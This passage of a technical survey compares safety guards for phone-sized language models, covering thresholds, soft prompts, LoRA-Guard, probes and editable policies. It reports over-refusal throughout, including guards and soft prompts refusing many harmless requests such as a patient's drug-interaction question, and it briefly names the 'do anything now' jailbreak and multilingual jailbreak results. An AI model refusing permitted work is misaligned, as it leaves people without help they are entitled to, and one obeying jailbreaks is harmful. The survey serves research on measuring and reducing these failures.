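A developer can reduce these false blocks by blocking a prompt only when the guard is very confident. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried this with two thresholds. The system blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and passed those scoring below 0.3. For scores in between, the generator wrote an answer and Jev checked the answer instead. The single threshold had blocked the question about suicide, which scored 0.59. With two thresholds, its answer reached the user because it scored only 0.03. The system still blocked the judo question, which scored 0.88 and whose answer scored 0.80.

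The two-threshold system refused 4.0% of the safe prompts and answered 5.6% of the harmful ones. Most of the improvement in over-refusal came from raising the threshold for immediate blocking. Without any response check, the system would have refused only 1.6% of the safe prompts and answered 6.5% of the harmful ones. The response check stopped seven more answers to harmful prompts and six more answers to safe ones. (Jev saw those answers without the user's prompts, so it had no way to know that a description of a massacre was for a television show.)

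The evidence is mixed on whether response checks cause fewer false blocks than prompt checks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2% of borderline cybersecurity requests when it checked only responses, and 10% when it also checked prompts. Chawla and colleagues found almost no difference on OR-Bench-Hard, where 34.5% of prompts were refused with a prompt check and 34.6% with a response check. A guard that reads the prompt along with the response may judge the prompt twice, as the first version of HaloGuard did.

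False blocks also accumulate across layers, because each added layer, or slice in Apple's Swiss cheese comparison, can stop harmless requests that the others let through. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a system prompt that encouraged refusals led the model to refuse 39% of the matched harmless prompts. At least one of six safeguards, including that system prompt but no guard model, refused 56%. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) acknowledges this tradeoff between safety and false blocks and notes that developers can turn on Llama Guard 3 for selected categories of harm only. A recipe app could then leave off the categories most likely to cause false alarms.

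### False blocks when harmful requests are rare

The compressed Llama Guard that Fedorov and colleagues built for phones wrongly flagged 8.4% of the harmless English items in Meta's test. Suppose a phone assistant receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them harmful, and the guard's recall is 90% (an assumed figure). The guard would catch 90 of the 100 harmful requests. It would also block 8.4% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 832, so fewer than one in ten of its 922 blocks would be correct.

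The general formula uses h for the share of requests that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false positive rate:

Precision = h × R / (h × R + (1 − h) × F)

With the same recall and share of harmful requests, at least half of the blocks are correct only if the false positive rate is at most about 0.9%, roughly a ninth of the measured rate.

The false-block rate on a phone may well be lower than 8.4%. Meta built its test around a list of hazards, so its harmless items probably include many on sensitive subjects. Most phone requests, such as summarizing an email about a school trip or making a dinner invitation friendlier, contain nothing that resembles those hazards.

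If only 5% of harmless requests resembled harmful ones at all, and the guard blocked 8.4% of these and 0.2% of the rest, its average false positive rate would be 0.61%. It would block about 60 harmless requests instead of 832, and 60% of its blocks would be correct. These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have published the real ones for phone assistants.

Precision would fall further if harmful requests were rarer. If they made up only 0.1% of requests, the guard would catch 9 and wrongly block about 61, even at the lower rate. Traffic also differs between apps. A diary app will receive more messages about self-harm and abuse than a keyboard that suggests replies, and many of them will come from people who need a careful answer rather than a block. Developers' complaints about false blocks, which the section on Apple covers, show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

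By the same arithmetic, a safety-tuned generator that refused 8.4% of harmless requests would also make more false refusals than correct ones. A guard has the advantage that the developer can measure its false blocks, ideally on requests that volunteers have agreed to share, and then adjust its threshold.

### A fair comparison that is still missing

No published study seems to compare a lightly tuned generator plus a guard with a safety-tuned version of the same generator, using models small enough for a phone. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not test a safety-tuned version of their generator or measure the quality of their generator's ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues compared methods of safety training but did not test the original models with a guard. In the comparison described earlier, Zhou and colleagues added checks to a generator that already had safety tuning.

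A proper experiment would start with one model of 1 to 4 billion parameters that has learned to follow instructions but has seen no refusal examples. The researchers would add a small guard to one copy without safety tuning it, safety-tune a second copy on data it wrote itself, and give a third both the tuning and the guard. They would adjust the guard's threshold and the amount of refusal training until each system allowed the same share of harmful responses, following Canale's advice to hold safety fixed.

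The tests would need to cover reasoning, instruction-following and common phone tasks such as summarizing messages, as well as XSTest, OR-Bench and a sample of real requests. The judge should come from a different model family than the guard. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence so far supports measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming that one must reduce the other.

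The systems should also have the same memory budget, which could work against the guard. A 440 MB guard uses as much memory as about 0.9 billion generator weights at 4 bits each. In Lee and colleagues' results, before any added safety training, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 20 points higher on reasoning than the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter version scored almost 10 points higher again. Those gaps are much larger than the loss from any of the six safety-training methods at the same sizes. If a phone has room for either a guard or a somewhat larger generator, a developer who mainly wants to preserve capability might do better to choose the larger generator and safety-tune it carefully.

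## Training the guard's judgments back into the generator

A developer who wants to keep the phone's memory for the generator can still use a guard during training. Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm, which designs phone processors, argue that running two language models takes too much memory and computation for a phone. In the test described earlier, a guard made almost all of Llama 3.2 1B's responses safe but doubled memory use and more than doubled computation. The researchers therefore train the generator to imitate the whole guarded system and put only the generator on the phone.

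With Llama 3.2 3B, a model about the size of Apple's, the same guard adds only 39% to the computation per token. Alfarra and colleagues' method adds 9% or 10% to that computation for each of the four generators they tested, and less than 1% to memory. The method also removes the wait for a complete response.

### A prompt made of numbers

A language model first turns each token into a vector. A soft prompt is a series of such vectors that training adjusts directly, so they need not correspond to any words. Zheng and colleagues did the same when they replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable numbers. Alfarra and colleagues place 100 vectors before the user's text. In Llama 3.2 3B each vector has 3,072 numbers, so the soft prompt takes up about 0.6 MB of memory at 16 bits per number. It uses as much context as 100 ordinary tokens, or 2.4% of a context window the size of Apple's.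 Tindall's *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content Moderation* describes a December 2025 demonstration in which Qualcomm showed the method running on a phone.

The generator's weights stay fixed, so a company can replace the soft prompt without shipping a new model. *Patching LLM like Software* (2025) argues for lightweight safety patches of this sort because vendors often release major versions only once or twice a year. But a soft prompt works only with the model it was trained with, so the company has to retrain the prompt whenever it updates the generator.

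### How the generator learns to imitate the guarded system

Let p(r | x) be the probability that the guarded system returns the response r to the prompt x, and q(r | x, W) the probability that the generator returns it with the soft prompt W in place. The total variation distance measures how far apart the two are:

Distance = ½ × sum over all r of |p(r | x) − q(r | x, W)|

It is 0 if the two systems behave identically and 1 if they never give the same response. Now let φ be any way of scoring responses between −1 and 1. Alfarra and colleagues prove that:

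|average φ under p − average φ under q| ≤ 2 × distance

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a response is safe, the scores run only from 0 to 1, so the factor of 2 is not needed. If 99% of the guarded system's responses are safe and the distance is 0.05, at least 94% of the imitation's responses are safe.

Nobody can add up every possible response, so the training works from samples. The unmodified generator writes an answer y to a training prompt. Llama Guard 3-1B reads both and gives g, its probability that the answer is safe. The generator then computes, with the soft prompt in place, how likely it would be to write y and how likely it would be to write a stock refusal. Training adjusts the 100 vectors to make this sum as large as possible:

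g × min(0, log[q(y | x, W) / g]) + (1 − g) × min(0, log[q(refusal | x, W) / (1 − g)])

The first part rewards the model for keeping an answer that the guard accepts, and the second rewards it for refusing where the guard would have intervened. With g at 0.95, almost all the weight is on keeping the answer. With g at 0.1, most of the weight is on refusing, and the cap at 0 means the model gains nothing by raising the probability of a refusal above 90%. The method needs prompts but no human labels. Alfarra and colleagues used 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and the training settled after about 200 updates.

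The training does not minimize the distance directly, so the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It starts from an upper bound that compares the model with one sampled answer at a time, then replaces probabilities with logarithms to make optimization easier. Suppose a generator chooses evenly among 1,000 good answers and the guard accepts them all. A model that copies this generator perfectly has a distance of 0, but the bound is 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small distance, and the evidence for the method comes from its test results.

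### Soft prompts against adapters and other training methods

On HarmBench, the soft prompt raised the share of responses judged safe by about 20 points, although the training prompts contained no adversarial requests like those in HarmBench. Training on five thousand prompts from ToxiGen, a hate-speech dataset, helped less than training on the BeaverTails prompts. Longer soft prompts made the model safer but required more computation.

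Alfarra and colleagues then used the same objective to train LoRA adapters with as many weights as the soft prompts, and steering vectors, which add one fixed vector to the output of a middle layer. The soft prompts were safest at all seven learning rates tested, in some cases by more than 20 points over the adapters. Steering vectors made the 1-billion-parameter Llama slightly safer and the 3-billion-parameter one less safe. However, matching the number of weights kept the adapters very small. An adapter ten times the size would still take up only about 6 MB and might have done better.

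Only two training objectives worked well, the total variation objective above and one based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a related measure with a looser guarantee. Training the soft prompt simply to predict text made the model slightly safer at low learning rates and less safe at high ones. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that rewards outputs the guard scores as safe, barely improved the HarmBench result. PPO, a more elaborate relative of REINFORCE, reached 75% with Llama 3.2 1B, about 4 points above the model with no soft prompt. It gained more relative to its starting point, because it began from random vectors that had cut the score to about 50%.

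### Whether the loss of usefulness is minimal

Alfarra and colleagues measured usefulness on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 processor, with the model's weights at 4 bits. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The first IFEval column below gives the share of instructions the model followed, and the second gives the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. The GSM8K columns give scores under lenient and strict rules for reading the answer. The last column comes from a separate test on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts labeled safe.

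| Llama 3.2 3B | IFEval, instructions | IFEval, whole prompts | GSM8K, lenient | GSM8K, strict | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68.9% | 58.4% | 52.5% | 52.2% | 27.3% |
| With a guard | – | – | – | – | 35.9% |
| Soft prompt, total variation | 65.4% | 53.5% | 48.5% | 49.6% | 36.1% |
| Soft prompt, KL | 67.7% | 57.0% | 45.1% | 45.0% | 84.6% |
| Soft prompt, text prediction | 42.7% | 28.6% | 19.3% | 19.3% | – |
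| Soft prompt, REINFORCE | 70.7% | 60.0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | – |

They describe the loss from their two methods as "minimal". That is fair for the KL version on IFEval, where it lost 1.2 points. But the KL version also lost 7.4 points on GSM8K, or one in seven of the problems the model had been getting right, and it refused 84.6% of the safe prompts. No one could ship an assistant that did that. The total variation version is the only practical one, and it lost 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on IFEval. Shi and colleagues found almost exactly the same GSM8K loss when they gave Llama 3.2 3B extra refusal training. So the soft prompt brings back the alignment tax that a separate guard avoids. (Some of the 4 points may be chance, since REINFORCE supposedly gained 2.4 without any training in mathematics.)

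The KL version's refusal rate on safe prompts was 48.7 percentage points higher than that of the guarded system it was meant to copy. By the guarantee, its average distance from that system on those prompts must be at least 0.487. The total variation version almost exactly matched the guard's refusal rate, including its false blocks. Unlike a guard, a soft prompt has no threshold that the developer could adjust to reduce those false blocks.

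These refusal rates may also look high because some of the "safe" prompts are harmful requests that happened to get a harmless answer. People labeled BeaverTails by judging each prompt together with a response, and many of its prompts came from attempts to provoke a model. Harmful requests are also hard to tell from harmless ones. In one of Alfarra and colleagues' examples, a user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, and the model with the soft prompt declines to discuss illegal activities. They present this as a success, but the question could just as well come from someone writing a history of the internet.

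### A teacher and a judge from the same family

Llama Guard 3-1B supplied the training signal and Llama Guard 3-8B judged the results, so the soft prompt may have learned mistakes that the two guards share.

Alfarra and colleagues checked this with Granite Guardian, a guard from IBM. It rated 92.25% of the unmodified 1-billion-parameter model's responses safe, and 98.25% with the soft prompt. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 95.75% to 98.5%. The soft prompt helped by this measure too, but only by 6 and 2.75 points. Across 400 prompts, unsafe responses fell from 31 to 7 for the smaller model and from 17 to 6 for the larger one. The two guards' ratings differ more on the starting point, since Llama Guard rated 71% of the unmodified smaller model's responses safe. Granite Guardian isn't clearly the better judge. In Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), it had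 an F1 of 66.7% on HarmBench responses, against 86.7% for Llama Guard 3.

The soft prompt also helped against attacks. On a well-known jailbreak that tells the model it can "do anything now", it raised Llama 3.2 3B's share of safe responses from 37% to 77%, leaving almost one in four unsafe. On 500 jailbreak prompts from other collections, the gain was a little over 5 percentage points.

Training a small model on a teacher's refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports training adapters for three models, including the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini wrote to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. The jailbreak success rate on a different multilingual test then rose for all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points. The adapters were trained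 on the teacher's text rather than a guard's probabilities, so the experiment doesn't refute the soft-prompt results. But it suggests that any such method should be tested on attacks and languages absent from its training data.

### Sharing the generator's weights with the guard

A middle course is to keep a guard on the phone but build it out of the generator. Both have to process the same text, so two full models duplicate much of the work. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues at Samsung, 2024) removes this duplication with an adapter that, when switched on, turns the generator into a guard.

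The adapter replaces a weight matrix W in the generator with:

W + (α / r) × A × B

A and B are long, thin matrices, and r is the width they share. Llama 3.2 1B has matrices of 2,048 by 2,048, or 4.2 million weights each. With r set to 32, A and B together have 131,072 weights. Training changes only A, B and a small output layer, which scores whether the text is safe and whether it falls into each of 14 categories of harm. Turning the adapter off and restoring the normal output layer leaves the phone with exactly the original generator, so this design has no alignment tax.

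The table compares LoRA-Guard with separate guards. Each cell gives F1 followed by the false positive rate.

| Guard | Added weights | BeaverTails | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 87% / 16% | 65% / 52% | 36% / 7% |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 3B | 9 million | 86% / 11% | 63% / 47% | 46% / 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 1 billion | 65% / 3% | 80% / 34% | 18% / 11% |
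| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 8 billion | 68% / 3% | 83% / 17% | 30% / 2% |

LoRA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails is weak evidence that it is the better guard, because only LoRA-Guard was trained on that dataset. On OpenAI's moderation set, whose harm categories differ, LoRA-Guard flagged about half of the harmless prompts. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails' low threshold for labeling content unsafe and suggest training on other data. The design allows this, but LoRA-Guard must be retrained for a new taxonomy, whereas Llama Guard can in principle follow a new list of categories in its prompt.

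They also tested two simpler baselines. In the first, they left out the adapter and trained only the output layer, about 29,000 weights. The guard on the 1-billion-parameter model still reached an F1 of 83% on BeaverTails, but it flagged 38% of harmless items. In the second, they asked the generators directly whether an exchange was harmful. The 1-billion-parameter model flagged 78% of the harmless items, and the 3-billion-parameter model flagged 99%. A small generator's internal states evidently contain much more information about harm than it can use when asked. This is a reason to doubt prompted filters on phone-sized models, even though Jiang and colleagues found that one worked well on a 7-billion-parameter model.

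LoRA-Guard saves memory but not computation. The guard takes up about 18 MB instead of hundreds of megabytes, but its adapter alters the generator's internal calculations, so the phone has to process the conversation a second time with the adapter on. By Alfarra and colleagues' operation counts, this second pass through a 3-billion-parameter generator takes about two and a half times as much computation per token as running a separate 1-billion-parameter guard.

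### Probes that read the generator as it writes

A probe avoids the second pass by using a small classifier to read the hidden states the generator has already computed for each token, without changing them. *ShieldHead* puts one on the last layer of a chat model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes with 12.6 million weights on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The probes took less than 1 millisecond, while generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Because a probe can run alongside the generator, the two together take as long as the slower one.

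Ant Group has trained probes, called SingProbes, for 29 open models, several of them small enough for a phone. Each probe reads three of the model's layers and scores every token for the intent of the request, the safety of the response and the risk that the response is made up. The training labels cover only whole responses. To find where the harm starts, the training gives more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as risky, once its scores differ enough to be informative. This takes much less compute than generating many continuations from each point, as the Qwen team did.

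The probe for Llama 3.2 1B has 4.2 million weights, which would occupy about 8 MB at 16 bits. Its average F1 was 85.7% on prompts and 84.7% on responses. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen, in strict mode, scored 84.0% and 85.6%. The 2.2-million-weight probe for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 84.0% and 83.6%. The prompt comparison favors the probes, because they scored each request while the generator was answering it, averaging over up to 512 tokens of the answer.

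On ordinary questions about mathematics, programming, science and general topics, the Llama 3.2 1B probe flagged 0.08% of responses, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged about as few. Those rates are consistent with the earlier guess that a guard might wrongly block 0.2% of requests that don't resemble harmful ones. The probe also seemed better than the streaming Qwen3Guard at locating the harmful part of a response, but it led only on two test sets that Ant Group built and tied on the third.

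A more serious doubt is whether the probe works as well on text that the generator writes itself. Most of these tests used responses from existing datasets. When Ling-3.0-tiny, with 7.9 billion parameters, wrote the responses, its probe agreed with the majority of three other detectors on 80.9% of them, compared with about 88% for two separate 8-billion-parameter guards. The probe on a 124-billion-parameter model did as well as the separate guards. Ant Group doesn't report this test for models smaller than Ling-3.0-tiny. It measured the probe's overhead, under 0.5% per token, on the 124-billion-parameter model with server software.

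*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) also points out that a probe works only with the generator it was trained on and can't screen a prompt before that generator starts processing it. A probe also needs access to the generator's internals. An app developer who ships an open model has that access, but Apple or Google would have to add the probe to a model built into the operating system.

It is also unclear how well a probe would work on a lightly tuned generator. Elesedy and colleagues used models that Meta had already trained as chat assistants, and Ant Group's small models had similar training. Safety tuning may be part of what makes harmful and harmless requests so easy to tell apart in the hidden states, in which case a probe would work less well on lightly tuned generators, where it is needed most.

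A probe can also control when an intervention is applied, which could reduce the capability loss that Alfarra and colleagues measured. Their soft prompt is always present, even for a mathematics problem. Ant Group tested a probe-controlled intervention in a medical model with 100 billion parameters. The intervention steers the model away from words favored by an adapter trained on medical errors. Leaving it on permanently cut the score on a mathematics competition from 66.7% to 60.0%. When a probe controlled it, it never came on during the competition, so the score didn't change. However, it turned only 12.6% of the model's medical errors into safe answers and made 1.8% of the safe answers worse.

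A phone could apply the same idea by using a small prompt classifier such as LiteLMGuard to add the soft prompt only to requests that look risky. Ordinary requests would then go to the unmodified generator, and a false alarm would make the generator more cautious instead of automatically blocking the request. No one seems to have tested this combination.

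## Policies that can be edited and refusals fixed in the weights

Suppose a clinic adds an assistant to its patient app, and the safeguards block any mention of controlled drugs. A patient who asks whether it is dangerous to take diazepam with oxycodone gets no answer. The developer wants to allow medical questions like this one but still block questions like how to buy oxycodone without a prescription. How much work that takes depends on which part of the system enforces the rule.

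### Five ways to change one rule

The download sizes below come from the designs in earlier sections, with a generator of 3 billion parameters.

| What enforces the rule | What the developer does | What users download | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Deletes drug names or adds permitted phrases | A few kilobytes | Admits harmful requests that use the same words |
| Guard's threshold | Raises the score needed to block | One number | Admits everything that scores in the same range |
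| Guard's written policy | Adds a sentence about medical questions | A few kilobytes | The guard may misapply the sentence |
| Adapter or soft prompt | Prepares examples, retrains and retests | 0.6 to 18 MB | Verdicts or answers on other subjects may change |
| Generator's own refusals | Retrains and retests the model | About 0.75 GB at 2 bits per weight | Any answer may change |

A word list is the quickest kind of policy to edit. In SAFESHIELD, Zhou and colleagues keep such lists in a configuration file that the developer controls, including a list of harmless phrasings. A request that matches this list goes straight to the next stage, even if the blocking rules or the attack detector would have rejected it. Adding the phrase "is it dangerous to take" would let the patient's question through, but also any harmful request that contained it. Only the output check could then stop the answer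 to the harmful request.

A threshold can't separate the two drug requests unless the guard already ranks them correctly. If the guard scores the patient's question at 0.66 and the illegal purchase at 0.62, no threshold can block the purchase without also blocking the question. A written policy can include the distinction, for example with a rule to flag requests for help obtaining drugs illegally but not questions about doses, side effects or interactions.

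Retraining takes longer than editing a policy, mostly because developers have to prepare examples and test the result. The training itself can be short, as it was for Alfarra and colleagues' soft prompt. For a model built into the operating system, only the company that makes it can retrain the main weights.

All three ways of editing a guard or word list can unblock an answer, but none can make the generator write one. If safety tuning has trained the generator to refuse questions about oxycodone, the patient will get a refusal even if the guard's policy permits an answer. Editing the safeguards can therefore add restrictions to any generator, but it can fully remove them only when the generator has had little safety tuning.

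### How guards learned to take a written policy

Llama Guard takes its categories from the prompt. Its drug category covers only help to "illegally produce, transfer, or consume" controlled substances, so the patient's question should pass without any edit to the policy. If the guard blocks the question anyway, it has misapplied the policy. Deleting the category might stop the false blocks, but the guard could then also let through requests about illegal purchases, unless its catch-all category for criminal planning covered them.

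Inan and colleagues tested how well the guard adapts by replacing its categories with those of OpenAI's moderation set. Its AUPRC rose only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service. But the two sets of categories overlap heavily, which is why the guard did well before any change. The test therefore provides little evidence about rules that differ from ordinary safety categories.

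Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built a test of such rules, DynaBench, in *DynaGuard*. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 training policies. GPT-4o labeled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models are most reliable that way, but the guard had to learn to check a whole policy at once. The 543 test conversations use none of the training rules. Some have a policy that permits what an ordinary guard might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting, which is very close to the clinic's problem.

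Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% on this test, even though the researchers had added a custom category for policy violations to its prompt. DynaGuard scored 65.2% with 1.7 billion parameters, 72.0% with 4 billion and 73.1% with 8 billion. Most of the difference came from the training data. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 26.7% without further training, only 33.3% after training on public safety data, and 75.4% after training on DynaBench's own policies. Ordinary safety data evidently teaches a guard to recognize certain harms but not to apply a rule it has just received.

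Other developers have tried to train this skill more directly. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) used contradictory examples to train a 9-billion-parameter model so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorizing them. Mistral AI built Shieldstral by merging the weights of several models. According to the company, one of these was good at applying common policies and another at making fine distinctions between policies.

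Shieldstral takes a policy as a short instruction and a yes-or-no question about the text. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a version converted for Apple devices, gives the example "Flag self-harm promotion; do not flag help-seeking or support resources". The clinic could write its drug rule in the same form. The policy is a string in the app's code, so changing it requires no new model. The guard returns a probability after a single pass over the text.

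OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, writes its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. A developer can read that reasoning to see why the model flagged the patient's question and then reword the policy. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning may contain invented content, including language that does not match the supplied policy.

The report also describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The guard with about 20 billion parameters did so for 43.6% of texts, and the 120-billion version for 46.3%. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and the 20-billion-parameter model from which OpenAI built the smaller guard scored 32.1%. Training for the task clearly helped, but even the best model gave more than half of the texts at least one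 wrong label. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat a guard that works from the written policy alone.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar policies

DynaGuard was trained on policies written in the same style as those in its test, so its scores may not carry over to other kinds of policies. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide a check in *AdaGuard*. In their test, AdaptiveSafety, guards examine records of AI agents using tools under policies of 1 to 100 rules. They trained their own guard, also called AdaGuard, on similar records. Some training examples kept the record the same but changed a permission in the policy so that the correct verdict changed. The table shows how often each guard correctly decided whether the policy had been broken.

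| Guard or model | Parameters | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| DynaGuard | 4 billion | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard | 0.6 billion | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard | 4 billion | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard | 8 billion | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Jev | Hosted service | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted service | 76.1% | 83.1% |

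A guard that never flagged anything would score about 50% on either test. Qwen3Guard nearly did this on DynaBench, where it caught only 2% of violations, because it kept to its built-in categories even when given the policy. DynaGuard and AdaGuard each did much better on the kind of policy they had trained on. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard lost 16 points on AdaptiveSafety, and the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard lost almost 13 on DynaBench. Feng and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that AdaGuard can handle policies it has never trained on.

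A developer who edits a policy also needs the guard to respond to the edit. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested this by deleting only the rule a conversation violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard changed its verdict in 36% of cases. If the clinic deleted a rule against discussing doses, such a guard might keep blocking many of the same questions. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first, although part of its lead may come from a tendency to label most conversations safe. Changing the order of the rules, which should have no effect, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

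The clinic's rule is an exception, and exceptions cause further trouble. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. The first policy had about 16 independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed rules in invented terms that no model could know from training. The guards had to name every violated rule and no others.

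The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard identified the full set of violated rules correctly in 36.8% of cases with independent rules, 2.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 0.0% with invented terms. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. These scores exaggerate the problem for an app that only needs to decide whether to show or block content, since a guard could miss one of six violated rules and still block correctly. But that doesn't easily explain why gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell so sharply when the rules had exceptions and conditions.

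The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard's second-level score rose from 2.3% to 28.4% when it was asked about one rule at a time and given the relevant exceptions. *SafePyramid* also reports that models often applied an exception because of a single phrase and missed the context that ruled it out. In the clinic's app, a mention of "my doctor" might lead the model to allow a request to buy oxycodone illegally. A few short, separate rules would probably work better than a general ban on drugs with a list of exceptions, and the developer should test both permitted and prohibited requests after every edit.

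### Whether such a guard fits on a phone

The smallest guards in these tests give little reason for confidence. On DynaBench, the 0.6-billion-parameter AdaGuard flagged 76% of the conversations that broke the policy and, by calculation from its published scores, 73% of those that didn't, so it barely told them apart. Its score fell from 82.6% on AdaptiveSafety, a far steeper drop than the larger versions had, although some of it may come from the change from tool records to conversations.

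The 1.7-billion-parameter DynaGuard has an F1 of 65.2% on DynaBench, about the same as a guard that flagged every conversation. Such a guard would have an F1 of about 66%, because almost half of the test conversations violate the policy. DynaGuard may be more useful than that, but we can't tell from its F1 alone.

The evidence is more encouraging at around 4 billion parameters. DynaGuard and AdaGuard models of that size were right more than 70% of the time on DynaBench. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *LPG* replaces written reasoning with 10 internal vectors. It averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests resembling its training data and ran about 11 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning.

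Memory is then the main obstacle. The weights of a 4-billion-parameter guard take up 2 GB at 4 bits each, more than two and a half times as much as those of a 3-billion-parameter generator at 2 bits. Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) describes a guard with 3.8 billion parameters, which would need nearly 2 GB at the same precision. A community version, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, can run offline on a laptop or even a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, but running it alongside a generator on a phone is harder.

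The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model has 21 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. It uses only 3.6 billion of them for each token, which saves computation, but the device must store all of them, which takes about 10.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Most phones couldn't spare that much, but a well-equipped laptop could. OpenAI also describes the gpt-oss-safeguard models as slow. For its own products, it uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that a larger reasoning model should examine.

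A developer could instead use the large guard before the app ships. The clinic could write its drug policy, have gpt-oss-safeguard label thousands of invented questions on a server, correct a sample of the labels by hand, and train a small classifier or adapter on the result. The phone would then hold a guard with the clinic's policy built in. The guard in *Iris Content Guard* (2026) is similar in that it learned 14 categories in training and receives no policy at run time. The clinic could no longer change a rule in minutes, but it would not depend on a small model to interpret the rule correctly.

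### Generators that follow a stated safety policy

A company can also make the generator's own refusals adjustable. In *Controllable Safety Alignment* (CoSA), Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not write, placed in the system prompt. The clinic would edit its config to let the model answer questions about medicines, and the same weights would decline those questions in another company's children's app.

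The training data combines each request with several configs, only some of which permit the risks it involves. The researchers collected several responses for each combination and penalized them slightly for each permitted risk, more for failing to address the request, and most for each forbidden risk. The best-scoring responses therefore answer the request with no more risky content than necessary. The researchers then trained the model on 122,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

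To score the result, let h be a response's helpfulness from 0 to 1, and let f be 1 if the response obeys the config and −1 if it doesn't.

Control score = average of h × f

A helpful answer adds to the score if the config permits it and subtracts from the score if the config forbids it, while a refusal counts as 0. The table shows results for configs involving weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers left out of training. All the systems use Llama 3.1 8B. The "instruction-trained" version had only supervised training on examples, so it is the closer of the two to a lightly tuned generator. The "perfect filter" is GPT-4o, which also judged the responses, so it removed every answer it would have counted as forbidden.

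| System | Helpful and permitted | Helpful but forbidden | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned, config in prompt | 14.7% | 2.9% | 0.091 |
| Safety-tuned, perfect filter | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.119 |
| Instruction-trained, config in prompt | 28.5% | 14.8% | 0.108 |
| Instruction-trained, filtering itself | 27.1% | 13.0% | 0.113 |
| Instruction-trained, perfect filter | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.230 |
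| Instruction-trained, CoSA | 35.7% | 5.4% | 0.236 |
| Safety-tuned, CoSA | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.293 |
| Safety-tuned, CoSA, filtering itself | 36.6% | 4.0% | 0.274 |

The first two rows confirm that a filter can't recover answers the generator refuses to write. Even with a perfect filter, the safety-tuned model gave helpful, permitted answers to only 14.7% of requests. The instruction-trained model gave them to almost twice as many, but it needed an excellent filter, because it caught few forbidden answers when it checked its own output.

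CoSA scored best overall, but only slightly above a perfect filter when both started from the same instruction-trained model (0.236 versus 0.230). In the control score, one helpful answer cancels out one forbidden answer. A clinic that gave forbidden answers several times more weight would prefer a nearly perfect filter, but no guard small enough for a phone is known to be that accurate.

Unlike a filter, CoSA can also change the answer. One config, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, ruled out alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the CoSA model wrote about one that served juice, coffee and tea. In the clinic's app, such a model might explain the danger of combining two drugs while leaving out how to obtain them. Requests that mixed allowed and forbidden content remained difficult, and the CoSA model sometimes wrote the forbidden part.

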